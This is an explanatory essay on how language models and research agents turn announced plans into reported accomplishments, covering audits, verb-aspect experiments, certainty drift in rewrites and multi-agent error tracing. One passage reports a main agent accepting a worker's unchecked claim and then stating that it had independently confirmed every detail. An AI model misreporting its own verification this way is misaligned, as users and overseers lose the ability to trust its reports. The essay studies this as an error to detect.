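None of the larger audits had a separate category for plans reported as accomplished facts. The table shows which category a grader would probably have used for this error.

| Audit | Closest published figure | Where "has opened" for "will open" would go |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EBU | 20% with significant accuracy issues | Accuracy, together with invented facts and wrong numbers |
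| de la Fuente and colleagues | 6% outdated and 6% inaccurate, in English | Inaccurate, together with invented deadlines and requirements |
| Dewey Square Group | 13.9% outdated or inaccurate | The same combined figure |
| States United | 6.9% and 8.2% with factual errors, later 0% | Factual errors of any kind |

Splitting these figures by type of error would help, but it wouldn't show how often assistants report plans as accomplished facts. An assistant can make this error only when describing something unfinished, so the rate has to be a share of the answers about such things. Those answers were probably a small minority in the EBU's study. If journalists had found the error in only 1% of all answers, the rate among answers about plans could still have been 10% or more.

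All four audits also graded whole answers to short questions. A research agent's report may describe the status of 30 projects, and this method would count it as one faulty answer whether it falsely said "opened" once or ten times. To catch these errors, a grader would also have to look up each project, because "has opened 40 clinics" sounds as plausible as "plans to open 40 clinics".

The voting data from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue could provide a first estimate. The answer key recorded upcoming changes to the law as well as the rules in force, and the institute offers all the answers and scores to researchers on request. Researchers could take the questions for which a change was pending in June 2026 and count the answers that gave the new rule as already in force. The estimate would be rough, because the institute ran each question only once per model and language, and a model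 can answer the same question differently each time.

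## Experiments on whether models read "was building" as "built"

Laboratory experiments can measure the error rate that the audits could not, but only for a narrower version of the error. Experimenters give a model a sentence about an action in progress, such as "The carpenter was building a gazebo", and ask whether the carpenter built a gazebo. The sentence leaves this open, but small models usually answer yes. For the invented clinics, a similar mistake would be to treat clinics under construction as clinics that have opened. The experiments are less informative about clinics that have only been announced.

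### Running, building and announcing

A verb phrase is telic if it has a built-in end point and atelic if it doesn't. "Build a gazebo" is telic because the building is complete only when the gazebo stands. "Run in the park" is atelic because a run has no point at which it becomes complete. The distinction depends on the whole phrase, not just the verb. *World Knowledge Resolves Some Aspectual Ambiguity* (Pruś, Steedman and Lopez, 2025) contrasts "to swim across the lake", which is telic, with "to swim in a lake", which is atelic.

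If "the boy was running" is true, "the boy ran" is also true, because any part of a run is running. But "the carpenter was building a gazebo" can be true of a carpenter who never built one, because part of the work on a gazebo is not a finished gazebo. Linguists call this difference between the two kinds of verb the imperfective paradox. According to *A Kind Introduction to Lexical and Grammatical Aspect* (2022), a telic verb, such as "build" in "build a gazebo", does not show whether the action reached its goal when it is in the imperfective, the form that presents an action as ongoing.

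It is a paradox because it's hard to explain what makes "was building a gazebo" true if there was never a gazebo. The linguist David Dowty proposed an answer in the 1970s, based on all the ways events could have continued from that moment if nothing had interfered. He called these inertia worlds. "The carpenter was building a gazebo" is true if the carpenter finishes the gazebo in every one of them. The real world may not be an inertia world, because storms happen and money runs out, so the sentence can be true even if the Gazebo was never finished.

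An announcement implies even less than a report of work in progress. *Temporal and Aspectual Entailment* (2019) distinguishes the progressive, which describes an event under way, from the future with "will", which introduces an event that may not happen. "The ministry was building 40 clinics" implies that work had begun, but "the ministry will build 40 clinics" does not. The paper also explains that the present perfect makes a claim about the present, so "Elizabeth has gone to Meryton" implies that she is there now. An assistant that writes "has opened 40 clinics" is therefore also telling the reader that the clinics are open today.

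The English progressive can express either an action under way or a plan. "The ministry is building 40 clinics" and "the ministry is opening 40 clinics next year" use the same verb form, but in the second case construction may not have started. An assistant that relies only on the verb form could mistake the plan for work in progress, and then mistake the work in progress for finished clinics.

### The ImperfectiveNLI test

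*The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models* (Ma and Miyao, 2026) tests models for the second of these mistakes. Its dataset, ImperfectiveNLI, contains 400 sentence pairs for natural language inference (NLI), the task of judging whether the second sentence follows from the first. The pairs use 100 telic and 100 atelic verbs, each once with an interruption and once without.

| Group | First sentence | Second sentence | Correct answer |
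| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: telic, interrupted | "The carpenter was building a gazebo, but a storm destroyed the frame…" | "The carpenter built a gazebo." | False |
| B: atelic, interrupted | "The athletes were running on the track", and then hail interrupted them | "The athletes ran on the track." | True |
| C: telic, outcome open | "The carpenter was building a gazebo." | "The carpenter built a gazebo." | Unknown |
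| D: atelic, outcome open | "The athletes were running on the track." | "The athletes ran on the track." | True |

Ma and Miyao gave the pairs to seven publicly downloadable models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters: versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen2.5, Yi-1.5, DeepSeek, Gemma 2 and GLM-4. The basic prompt told the model to act as a strict logician, rely only on the text and make no common-sense assumptions.

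The first measure is the teleological bias rate (TBR), the share of items in a group that the model marks "True":

TBR = number of "True" answers in the group ÷ number of items in the group

In group C, every "True" is an assumed completion, so a perfect model scores 0. The second measure is the aspectual awareness gap, which compares the two groups without interruptions:

Awareness gap = accuracy in group D − TBR in group C

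A model that gets everything right scores 1 − 0 = 1. A model that always answers "True" scores 1 − 1 = 0, and one that always answers "Unknown" also scores 0, because it gets none of group D right. To score high, a model must therefore treat the two kinds of verb differently.

With the basic prompt, six of the seven models had a bias rate between 0.94 and 1.00 in group C. Qwen2.5 did best, at 0.53. All seven were at least 97% accurate in group D, but this means little for the six, which seem to have accepted "built" as readily as "ran". Their awareness gaps were 0.06 or less, compared with 0.44 for Qwen2.5.

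Group A should have been easier, because the storm destroys the gazebo before it is finished, but the models still answered "True" in 46% to 75% of cases. Ma and Miyao conclude that the expectation of success can override an explicit interruption. However, the interruption roughly halved the rate of "True" answers for five of the models, and Qwen2.5 was the only model that showed no improvement.

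The accuracy figures for group A make this error look more common than it was. Gemma 2 was right only 3% of the time, but it answered "True" in half the cases. Nearly all its other answers were presumably "Unknown", which is defensible because the carpenter could have started again after the storm. The 50% is the relevant figure for overstated status, and it is still a poor result.

### The cost of making models more careful

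Ma and Miyao tried three prompts to correct the error. In the first, they explained the rule about the two kinds of verb. In the second, they asked the model to reason about whether the action had an end point and whether anyone had completed it. In the third, they asked for three scenarios in which the action took place but the result did not follow. The table shows how the prompts affected two of the models.

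| Prompt | Qwen2.5: bias in C | Qwen2.5: accuracy in D | Llama 3.1: bias in C | Llama 3.1: accuracy in D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| With the rule | 0.09 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.99 |
| Step by step | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Three failure scenarios | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The rule cut Qwen2.5's bias from 0.53 to 0.09, but its accuracy on valid inferences fell from 0.97 to 0.72. It rejected more than a quarter of the atelic inferences, such as the one from "was running" to "ran". Its awareness gap still rose from 0.44 to 0.63, an improvement overall. Llama 3.1 improved without losing accuracy in group D, but it also answered "False" to 19% of the items in group C. That answer means the carpenter hadn't built the gazebo, when the sentence left this open. The same mistake about a ministry's clinics could understate their status.

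The rule had little or no effect on other models. Mistral's bias fell from 0.97 to 0.94 and DeepSeek's stayed at 1.00, even though the prompt used "was building" as an example of a verb that does not imply completion. An instruction telling an assistant not to confuse plans with results may be just as ineffective, so developers would have to test whether it changes the answers.

Step-by-step reasoning reduced the bias in every model, but it also led some to doubt simple statements about running. One response described the athletes' run as "ongoing or at least not explicitly completed", although someone who was running has run even if they haven't finished. With the third prompt, Llama 3.1 no longer inferred that any action had been finished, but it also rejected every valid inference in group D. Its awareness gap was 0.00, the same as with the basic prompt, but for the opposite reason.

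The third prompt partly caused that result. It asks for three ways in which athletes could have been running without having run. There are none, so a model that follows the instruction has to invent them, which then gives it grounds for answering "Unknown". This result is a reason to avoid telling an assistant to look for reasons why a project might have failed before it describes the project's status.

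### Model size and the search for a cause

Larger models did much better. Ma and Miyao tested five sizes of Qwen2.5 with the basic prompt. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, marked every unfinished action as complete. The bias rate was 0.53 at 7 billion parameters, 0.61 at 14 billion, 0.09 at 32 billion and 0.16 at 72 billion. Accuracy in group D stayed at 0.92 or above, so the larger models were not simply more cautious.

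Ma and Miyao call this relationship monotonic, meaning that performance improves at every step, but in their results the 14-billion-parameter model did worse than the 7-billion one, and the largest did slightly worse than the second largest. The big improvement came between 14 and 32 billion parameters. Interruptions remained difficult even for the two largest models, which were right on only 53% and 43% of group A. Ma and Miyao don't report how many of the wrong answers were "True", so it isn't clear how often these models claimed that a ruined gazebo had been built.

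The type of verb mattered too. In group A, the seven smaller models averaged 18% accuracy on verbs of creation, such as "build", "construct" and "establish", and 46% on verbs of motion towards a goal, such as "cross". Reports about building clinics and reactors use verbs of creation, so they may be more prone to this error. But the dataset has only eight verbs of motion, so one changed answer moves a model's score on them by more than 12 points, and in group C the difference between the two types was only about seven points.

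Ma and Miyao suggest that the bias comes from reporting bias in the training text. People tend to mention a goal when it matters to the outcome, which often implies that someone achieved it. Finished novels get reviewed, for example, while most abandoned ones are never written about. A model trained on such text could learn that people who build things finish them. This is plausible, but they did not test it, for instance by counting how often "was building" precedes a finished building in training data. They also consider a simpler explanation, that the models assume that if someone was doing something, they did it. This shortcut would explain the near-identical results in groups C and D, but a model that used only this shortcut would have ignored the storm in group A.

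Whatever the cause, the expectation of success is a poor guide to how large industrial projects turn out, as the fate of the coal plants planned in 2015 shows.

Another possibility is that models cannot distinguish "was building" from "built". To investigate this, Ma and Miyao compared the two forms' embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model represents a phrase. If confusion between the forms caused the error, models should have made the most mistakes on verbs with the most similar embeddings. Instead, they made fewer mistakes on verbs of motion than on verbs of creation, even though the two forms were slightly more similar for motion (a median of 0.78) than for creation (0.75). Ma and Miyao infer that models represent the difference but that expectations about success override it when the models answer.

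The evidence for this is weak. The embeddings came from BERT, an older model not among the seven models, so they cannot show what happens inside Llama or Qwen2.5. The correlation between similarity and bias was strong, at −0.93, but it is based on four classes of verb and has a p-value of 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

### People also assume completion

ImperfectiveNLI has no human answers to compare with the models'. Three native English speakers rated the grammar, fluency and clarity of its sentences, but they did not take the test. *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025) does compare models with people. It uses 16 short stories from earlier research on human readers and tests seven models, including GPT-4o and open models of up to 72 billion parameters, with 30 versions of each prompt.

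In one story, Lena either "ran" or "was running" down the stairs. The model then had to judge a phrase such as "Lena downstairs" or "Lena not downstairs" as true, false, both or impossible to decide. When stories used the completed form, models and people both gave the expected answer to phrases without "not" 88% of the time. When stories used the ongoing form, models accepted phrases with "not" only 18% of the time, compared with 71% for people. Models correctly rejected phrases without "not" 35% of the time, compared with 61% for people. This second gap was about half as large, so trouble with negation may explain part of the 18% result.

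The scoring is also questionable, because "Lena was running down the stairs" leaves open whether she reached the bottom, and ImperfectiveNLI would count the answer as unknown. But the models chose "both" or "can't decide" in only 9% of their answers, so reasonable caution doesn't explain most of their mistakes. In most of them, the model treated Lena as already downstairs.

The same models did respond to the verb form in another task. In one story, Rob either "washed" or "was washing" the dishes, and later there was a loud noise. When de Langis and colleagues asked what caused the noise, the models, like people, named the dishes more often if Rob "was washing" them, although they did so less often than people.

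A more serious objection to these tests is that people also assume completion, often correctly. In *Human Temporal Inferences Go Beyond Aspectual Class*, Pruś, Steedman and Lopez (2024) asked 108 native English speakers whether "I was eating a strawberry" necessarily means that "I ate a strawberry" is true, and repeated the question for dozens of other phrases. The theoretically correct answer was no for 30 telic phrases, but people leaned strongly towards no on only four of them, including "write a novel", and leaned towards yes on 14. One participant described estimating how likely the person was to finish, which is sensible for strawberries because people usually finish eating them.

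Some of the models' apparent bias may therefore be ordinary common sense, although Ma and Miyao told them in the prompt not to use it. People do not always agree even when an interruption is stated. When Pruś and colleagues added interruptions to the phrases in their 2025 study, people moved clearly towards "no" on only about half of the telic phrases that describe an extended action. They remained divided over whether someone who gave up before the last chapter had "read a book". They also moved towards "no" on "cook at home", which is supposed to be atelic. Ma and Miyao include "cook" among their atelic verbs, so at least a few of the answers they count as correct are debatable.

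The objection is weaker for a research report. A ministry is much more likely to leave a clinic unfinished than a diner is to leave a strawberry unfinished, so guessing that the action was completed is less reliable. A reader who sees "the ministry has opened 40 clinics" followed by a citation also can't tell that the assistant guessed. If the assistant has good reason to think the clinics are open, it can write that they were due to open in the spring and have probably done so.

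GPT-4 came closer to this kind of judgement than the small models did. Pruś and colleagues asked it about each phrase 100 times at each of three randomness settings. It never agreed that someone who was building a house had necessarily built one. It agreed in 94% of cases for the strawberry, 0% when a bird stole the fruit, and 5% for a three-course meal. It also made a mistake that is hard to explain. It never inferred "I read a book" from "I was reading a book", but did so 85% of the time when the sentence added that the reader had given up before the end.

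*CoRE* (Vallurupalli and Ferraro, 2025) found that models struggled most when the right answer was that they could not tell. The study tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and four open models on ongoing and completed actions, with and without a story for context. It scored each possible answer with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses cases where that answer is right or gives it when it is wrong. For "unsure", GPT-4o scored 0.15 without a story, and no other model exceeded 0.09. Scores on uncertain cases could depend heavily on how the question was worded. A more direct question about whether an outcome was true in the story raised GPT-4o to 0.46, while the next best model reached 0.24.

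### What the results leave open about newer assistants

None of these experiments on ongoing and completed actions tested a frontier model from 2026. The strongest models tested, GPT-4, GPT-4o and the largest Qwen2.5, date from 2023 and 2024. The bias rates of 53% to 100% come from small models under one prompt, so they don't show how often a current research assistant overstates how far something has progressed. The improvement with model size and GPT-4's answers about houses suggest that newer models misread ongoing actions as completed much less often in single sentences. Those models would have to be tested to find out how much less often, whether they still overlook interruptions, and whether longer reasoning makes them doubt things that did happen.

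A model with a perfect score on ImperfectiveNLI could still write an inaccurate report. In the test, models get a direct question and can answer "Unknown", whereas an assistant writing about rural health has to notice without being asked that the status of the clinics is uncertain. Assistants in the American voting audit often left out the Utah ballot rule unless someone asked about it directly. Ma and Miyao also used short English sentences built from templates, and they expect longer and messier texts to be harder. But longer texts can also help, because they may contain a date or a later event that shows whether something was completed. In the *CoRE* experiments, GPT-4o improved considerably when it could read the story.

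ImperfectiveNLI also has no group of sentences with "will build", so it cannot show whether models mistake an announcement for a result. The closest evidence comes from *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026), which tested which verb tense four models favoured after the name of a real event. The models favoured the past tense even for events still in the future, so a research agent that has to supply the missing verb in a note such as "Ministry, 40 clinics, 2027" could report a plan as done.

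## How tentative wording hardens when text is rewritten and passed between agents

A research agent rewrites its source material several times while producing a report, and each rewrite can drop a "may" or a "plans to". So an agent that reads an announcement correctly can still misreport it. Researchers have measured how rewriting changes the certainty of a claim, and have traced errors through the logs of research agents. These studies don't count plans reported as accomplished facts, but they show where the words that mark a plan could get lost.

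### Measuring a change in certainty

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, studied how models distort certainty when they rewrite text. In one example, a chest X-ray report gave a chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for extra empty space behind the breastbone. When Qwen3 8B, a small model, paraphrased the sentence, it attributed the space to the disease. A doctor who read only the paraphrase might start treating a condition that the radiologist had suggested as a possibility.

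The study used 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of them chosen for their tentative wording. Five models paraphrased each sentence. They also rewrote each scientific finding as a *New York Times* journalist would and simplified each X-ray sentence for a patient.

If c(x) is how certain a text x sounds, on a scale from 0 to 1, the change for one sentence is:

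δ = c(rewrite) − c(original)

A positive δ means that the rewrite sounds more certain. The certainty distortion (CD) of a set of rewrites is the share in which the level changed at all:

CD = number of pairs with δ ≠ 0 ÷ number of pairs

Suppose a model rewrites 100 sentences, making 30 more certain and 20 less certain. Its distortion is 50%, and it raises certainty 1.5 times as often as it lowers it.

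A sentence's wording doesn't give c directly, so Belem and colleagues used another model, GPT-5.4-mini, to compare the two texts. They labelled the texts "Text A" and "Text B", without indicating which was the original, and the model chose one of five answers from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B". Because the order of the texts may affect the choice, the model then compared the same pair in the opposite order. If it chose the same text both times but with different strength, they used the weaker answer. If it chose different texts, they counted the pair as unchanged.

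To check the judge, the researchers asked 129 people to rate a sample of 240 pairs. People agreed only weakly with one another, scoring about 0.25 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. The judge's ratings correlated with the group's average at 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a typical participant. The judge is therefore a reasonable stand-in for the average reader, although readers could disagree about many individual sentences.

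### How often the wording shifted

The table gives the percentage of rewrites in which certainty changed. The last two columns show the ratio of rewrites that raised certainty to rewrites that lowered it for each model.

| Model | Finding, paraphrased | Finding, as news | X-ray, paraphrased | X-ray, simplified | Up/down, science | Up/down, X-rays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
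| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. Llama was the main exception. It raised and lowered certainty equally often for scientific findings, and lowered it more often for X-rays. GPT-5.4-nano also raised and lowered certainty about equally often for the findings.

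The highest figure, 75%, includes even slight shifts in certainty. When Belem and colleagues counted only the pairs that the judge rated clearly different, the rate for news rewrites fell to between 4.3% and 15.6%. Four of the five models still raised certainty more often than they lowered it. The measured rate also depends on the method. An older classifier, which scores each text separately, detected shifts in 29% to 42% of the same news rewrites.

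Asking for news style made every model's distortion worse. Claude and Gemini often adopted the phrases of science journalism. Where one paper said its studies "provide evidence" that growth factors can make an amputation wound regenerate, Claude's version began "Scientists have discovered". Shorter rewrites were more likely to sound more certain, since cutting words often means cutting qualifiers. But even when news rewrites were within one word of the original's length, several models raised certainty about half the time.

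Removing the randomness from a model's output, so that it always picks the most probable next word, increased distortion by 9% to 20%, mostly by making claims more certain. Larger models did better in some families but not in others. On news rewrites, Claude Opus 4.7 changed certainty in 55.7% of cases, against 74.8% for the smaller Haiku. The full GPT-5.4 changed it in 46.1%, about the same as the nano version. The full model made claims more certain in only 15.1% of cases, and more tentative about twice as often.

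When the researchers told the models to preserve the meaning, preserve the degree of certainty and not hallucinate, average distortion in news rewrites fell from 64.3% to 41.9%. The instruction about certainty roughly balanced increases and decreases in certainty, but about 40% of the rewrites still differed from their originals. An agent with this instruction could seem unbiased on average while overstating some projects and understating others.

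For a research agent, repeated rewrites matter more than any single one. Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output five times and compared every version with the original. For scientific findings, most of the change came with the first paraphrase, but for X-ray sentences the change kept growing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the X-ray sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. In one chain, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present". The X-ray sentences had about three times as many tentative words as the scientific ones, so there may have been more of these words left to remove after the first paraphrase.

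The researchers also tested whole documents, which is closer to what a research assistant does. When the models paraphrased or summarised 500 academic abstracts, they changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims, and raised it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. But nobody has checked this version of the judge against human ratings.

It isn't clear why models make tentative wording sound more certain. They may learn confident phrasing from science journalism, or training on human preferences may reward decisive answers. Belem and colleagues tested a third explanation, that models strengthen the claims they already believe, and found no meaningful correlation.

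### A certain plan is still a plan

Certainty and status are different properties of a sentence, as four versions of a claim about the invented clinics show.

| | Tentative | Certain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not yet open | "The ministry may open 40 clinics." | "The ministry will certainly open 40 clinics." |
| Open | "The ministry appears to have opened 40 clinics." | "The ministry has opened 40 clinics." |

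Changing "the clinic may open" to "the clinic will certainly open" makes the claim more certain, but readers can still tell that the clinic isn't open yet. Changing "will certainly open" to "has opened" is a much more serious error, because a patient could try to go there, yet a judge that compares only confidence might find little difference between the two. The study's rates therefore can't be used to measure how often rewrites overstate status, since they would include many harmless changes and could miss some of the worst ones.

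The two kinds of change can also happen together. The closest example in the study is a sentence concluding that 12 weeks of vitamin D and circuit training "would have positive effects" on abdominal fat in a group of elderly women. Claude paraphrased this to say that the programme "significantly reduced" abdominal fat, which turns an expected effect into a measured result. The researchers may well have measured such a reduction and described it in awkward English, but Claude couldn't have known that from the one sentence it saw.

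### People inflate claims too

An assistant may also start from a source that already overstates the facts. According to Belem and colleagues, who cite studies from 2009, 2016 and 2024, people inflate around 30% of scientific findings when they report them in press releases, news and social media. If an assistant accurately repeats an inflated press release, its text will match the release, so a reader would have to check the underlying paper to find the error.

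The 30% figure counts only inflation, so it is not comparable with the models' distortion rates, which also include claims that became more tentative. For a closer comparison, the researchers ran their judge on human-written news sentences about the same scientific findings. Certainty had changed in 23.9% of them, against 44.3% to 75.3% for the models. This suggests that the models did more than imitate ordinary science news. However, the journalists could have read the whole paper or interviewed its authors, whereas the models saw one sentence and had to rewrite it. A fair test would give both the same sentence and instructions.

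Government announcements can have the same problem. Four months before the law changed, a European Parliament headline described the AI Act's deadline as delayed. A model that makes the wording of such a headline even stronger adds its own error to the press office's.

### Finding the agent that introduced an error

Several agents may handle a claim before it reaches the report, so a reader who finds a mistake can't tell which agent made it. Hirsch and colleagues developed a way to trace these errors. They started with sentences in the final report that lacked adequate support from their citations. They compared each one with the material received by the orchestrator, the agent that assembles the report. If the orchestrator had added something or lost a necessary citation, they attributed the error to it and stopped. Otherwise, they repeated the test on the agent that had supplied the material.

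In reports on 20 research questions, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports from Nvidia's AI-Q arose at the orchestrator and 14.8% at the researcher, the agent that writes notes. The orchestrator accounted for 52.6% of the errors in MS-Agent's reports and all of the errors in reports from a third system, TrajectoryKit.

About 70% of the errors by AI-Q's orchestrator concerned citations, such as leaving one out when it paraphrased a note, so the 84.7% is not the share of faulty claims that it invented. The other 30% were hallucinations, which in this study include any statement that the agent's inputs only partly support. Changing "plans to open" in a note to "has opened" would be a hallucination under this definition, but Hirsch and colleagues did not count such changes separately.

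The method may also attribute too many errors to the orchestrator. It works backwards and stops at the first fault it finds, so if the researcher invents a claim and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the error is attributed to the orchestrator. When the team checked samples of each agent's work, AI-Q's researcher made mistakes in 70.8% of its sentences, compared with 30.9% for the orchestrator. Some of the researcher's faulty sentences presumably never reached the final report, and others may have been counted as the orchestrator's citation errors.

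In these systems, summaries of single pages had far fewer mistakes than answers that combined several pages. MS-Agent's single-page summaries had mistakes in 0.9% of sampled sentences, compared with 62.0% for AI-Q's search service, which writes one answer from several pages. The systems used different models, so combining pages may not explain the whole difference. A system that combines pages can also attach the word "opened" to the wrong number of clinics.

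One error in AI-Q began with an invented commitment. The retrieved articles were about a new US Space Force office that coordinates work in the region between the Earth and the Moon. The search service's answer included a promise to share tracking data with NASA and others through joint databases, but none of the retrieved pages contained that promise. The researcher repeated that the office "will integrate" the data and attached links to real articles. In the final report, the orchestrator wrote that the Space Force had "plans to integrate tracking data" into shared databases, again with real links.

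The orchestrator's wording was suitably cautious, which would probably have made a reader trust it more, but the plan itself had no source. Somebody therefore has to confirm that the plan exists, as well as check that the report says "plans to" instead of "has".

Hirsch and colleagues tried two simple changes to AI-Q. In one, they told the orchestrator not to use information without citations. In the other, they replaced the researcher's notes with extracts from the pages those notes cited. Each change raised the share of claims with adequate citations from 64.5% to about 70%, but the standard errors were around four points, so some of this gain could be chance. The extracts also raised the share of relevant citations from 87.6% to 94.1%. This improvement would be expected if the notes had introduced errors, since an extract keeps the source's own verbs.

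### When one agent's report becomes another's evidence

An agent can also overstate how thoroughly it has checked a claim. For *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 2,790 logs of agents answering difficult research questions. They divided each log into stretches with a single purpose, such as searching or choosing between candidates, and expert annotators marked those with harmful errors.

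In one case, the task was to find the title of a 2008 essay whose author had later given seven invited talks on the Siege of Leningrad in two years. The main agent delegated part of the search to a worker agent, which reported that the historian Alexis Peri matched the description, including the seven talks. But the log showed no searches by the worker, and several of the talks the worker listed were not clearly about the siege. The main agent still accepted the claim and wrote as if it had confirmed every detail independently, and it repeated this in its final report.

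The essay title was correct, so a test that graded only the final answer would have given full marks. Wang and colleagues found errors in 36.9% of the logs that ended in a correct answer. For a claim about status, the equivalent would be a worker that writes "the clinics appear to be open" and a main agent that reports "we confirmed that the clinics are open" when they might be open but nobody has checked.

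The errors were concentrated near the end of the work. Annotators marked as harmful 2.9% of the stretches in which the agent searched, 60.5% of those in which it decided on an answer, and 51.8% of those in which it wrote the final response. An unsupported guess does little damage while the agent is exploring, but becomes a harmful error when the agent starts to rely on it. The later figures include mistakes carried over from earlier stages, so they don't show that most errors began there.

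One remedy is to pass on the doubt together with the claim. *LProp* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in agents, warns that if a handoff keeps a result but omits its uncertainty, later steps may treat a tentative judgement as reliable. Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested the effect of passing on a claim's support with the claim. They took claims that Wikipedia neither supported nor contradicted and passed each one through five agents, which were told to write "a concise verified summary" for the next agent but received no evidence they could use to verify the claim.

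In a chain of five agents that all used the same model, 74.7% of the claims kept their original meaning after the first agent and 62.7% after the fifth. In a chain of five different models, the share fell from 93.5% to 31.3%. By the end of the mixed chain, 28.9% of the outputs had added information and 20.7% contradicted the original claim. More than half of the fall occurred at the fourth agent, Mistral, so that one model may explain much of the difference between the two kinds of chain.

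Cao and Dou then gave each agent a structured record with the claim, its source, its evidence and whether anything supported it. In the chains with a single model, more than 96% of the claims kept their meaning at every stage. This is a large improvement, but the labels may not explain all of it. Agents in this version returned the claim as a field in a record instead of writing a free summary, which probably made them more likely to copy it. The models were also small, with four to eight billion parameters. Even so, copying may be the right behavior for a research agent when the exact verb matters.

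### Writing from search excerpts

An agent that writes from search excerpts without opening the pages may never see the paragraph that shows whether a project has started. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, measured how often this happens. They asked models with web search switched on about 225 facts that had changed after the models' training ended, such as a company's chief executive or a footballer's club.

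GPT-5.6 Luna, a commercial model using its own search tool, opened no pages in 53.6% of the cases where it searched. In August 2026, the researchers asked it whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March, but the model answered yes, citing an outdated article on PayPal's website. It had searched once and opened none of the 18 results.

The team also gave seven model configurations identical search results. Answers were out of date 6.4% of the time when the model opened no page, and 1.3% of the time when it opened and cited one. On sports questions, the open-weight models, which anyone can download, gave outdated answers 20.2% of the time when they used only the search excerpts and 2.1% of the time when they cited a page they had opened.

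Part of this gap may reflect differences between the models, since the least accurate one, Qwen3 8B, was also the most likely to answer without opening a page. But a separate test suggests that access to the page itself helps. Gemma 4 31B endorsed 14 of 50 outdated sports claims when it had to find the right page among the search results, and none when the researchers put the page in its prompt. Qwen3 8B endorsed half as many claims when given the page, but that was still 8 of 49, so having the page doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

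Most of these errors involved outdated information, and an old excerpt saying that clinics "will open" could similarly lead a model to describe them as still planned after they have opened. Walters and colleagues did not test the opposite case, in which an excerpt omits the words that show a project is only planned.

Miller found the problem by accident while using AI tools to research community health programmes. One Claude chat had run dozens of searches, while another had read the full pages about a single programme. Miller asked the first chat to check the second one's work, and it wrongly "corrected" several details, including the date of an open-source release and the name of a journal. Its excerpts were incomplete, but nothing in them showed this. This is one person's experience, though it fits the larger study.

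Excerpts can also crowd out everything else an agent has collected. In the agents examined in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026), excerpts made up 66% to 85% of the text the model was working with, and pages the agent had opened made up only 2% to 16%.

Removing excerpts would be a mistake, however, because agents use them to decide what to read. *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026) found that removing short excerpts chosen to match the question lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 6.8 percentage points. *Coarse-to-Fine Search with Context Management for Deep Research* (2026) reports that agents answered more accurately when the search tool selected the most relevant passage from each result and let them expand the text around it. That test used fixed document collections, where pages can't go out of date as they can on the live web.

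An extract preserves the source's wording better than a note does, which may be why extracts helped AI-Q. But it leaves out the rest of the page. An agent could use extracts to choose its sources, then open the full pages before writing that a clinic, a law or a reactor has reached a particular stage.

### One announcement, four rewrites

The following chain is an invented illustration. The ministry's announcement contains four qualifiers, and the agent drops one at each step.

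| Stage | Text | What it has lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Announcement | "Subject to funding, the ministry intends to open 40 rural clinics by 2027." | Nothing |
| Search excerpt | "…the ministry intends to open 40 rural clinics by 2027." | The funding condition |
| Summary | "The ministry will open 40 rural clinics by 2027." | The statement that this is an intention |
| Note | "The ministry will open 40 rural clinics." | The date |
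| Final report | "The ministry has opened 40 rural clinics." | The future tense |

Each version looks similar to the one before it. The excerpt copies the ministry's words exactly, so a program that only searches the announcement for those words would accept it. The summary sounds more certain, which a judge like the one in the certainty study might notice, but it still places the clinics in the future. The note is worded as confidently as the summary but leaves out the date, so the orchestrator can't tell whether the clinics are due next month or should have opened last year.

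Only the final rewrite says that the clinics are open. A fact-checker that compared the report with the note should catch this, because "will open" does not support "has opened".

Comparing each version with the announcement, rather than with the previous version, would also reveal the missing condition and date. The agent can make this easier by copying the ministry's full sentence and the publication date into its notes and leaving both unchanged when it rewrites the rest.

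## Training data that labels whether events happened and promises were kept

A fact-checker has to recognise that "will open" and "has opened" are different claims. Researchers have been labelling this difference by hand for more than 15 years in collections of text called corpora, and developers can use the labels to train or test models. The labels record what a text presents as having happened. Whether a ministry kept its promise is harder to determine, because that depends on what happened afterwards.

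### Five events in one sentence

An annotator would separately label each of the five events in this invented sentence: "The ministry opened two clinics in March, plans to open 38 more by 2027 and denies that it has closed any."

| Event | Label | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "opened" two clinics | Certainly happened | The writer states it as a fact |
| "plans" | Certainly happening | The ministry does have a plan |
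| "open" 38 more | Unknown | A plan doesn't settle whether the clinics will open |
| "denies" | Certainly happened | The writer states that the ministry made the denial |
| "closed" | Unknown for the writer, certainly did not happen for the ministry | The writer reports the denial without endorsing it |

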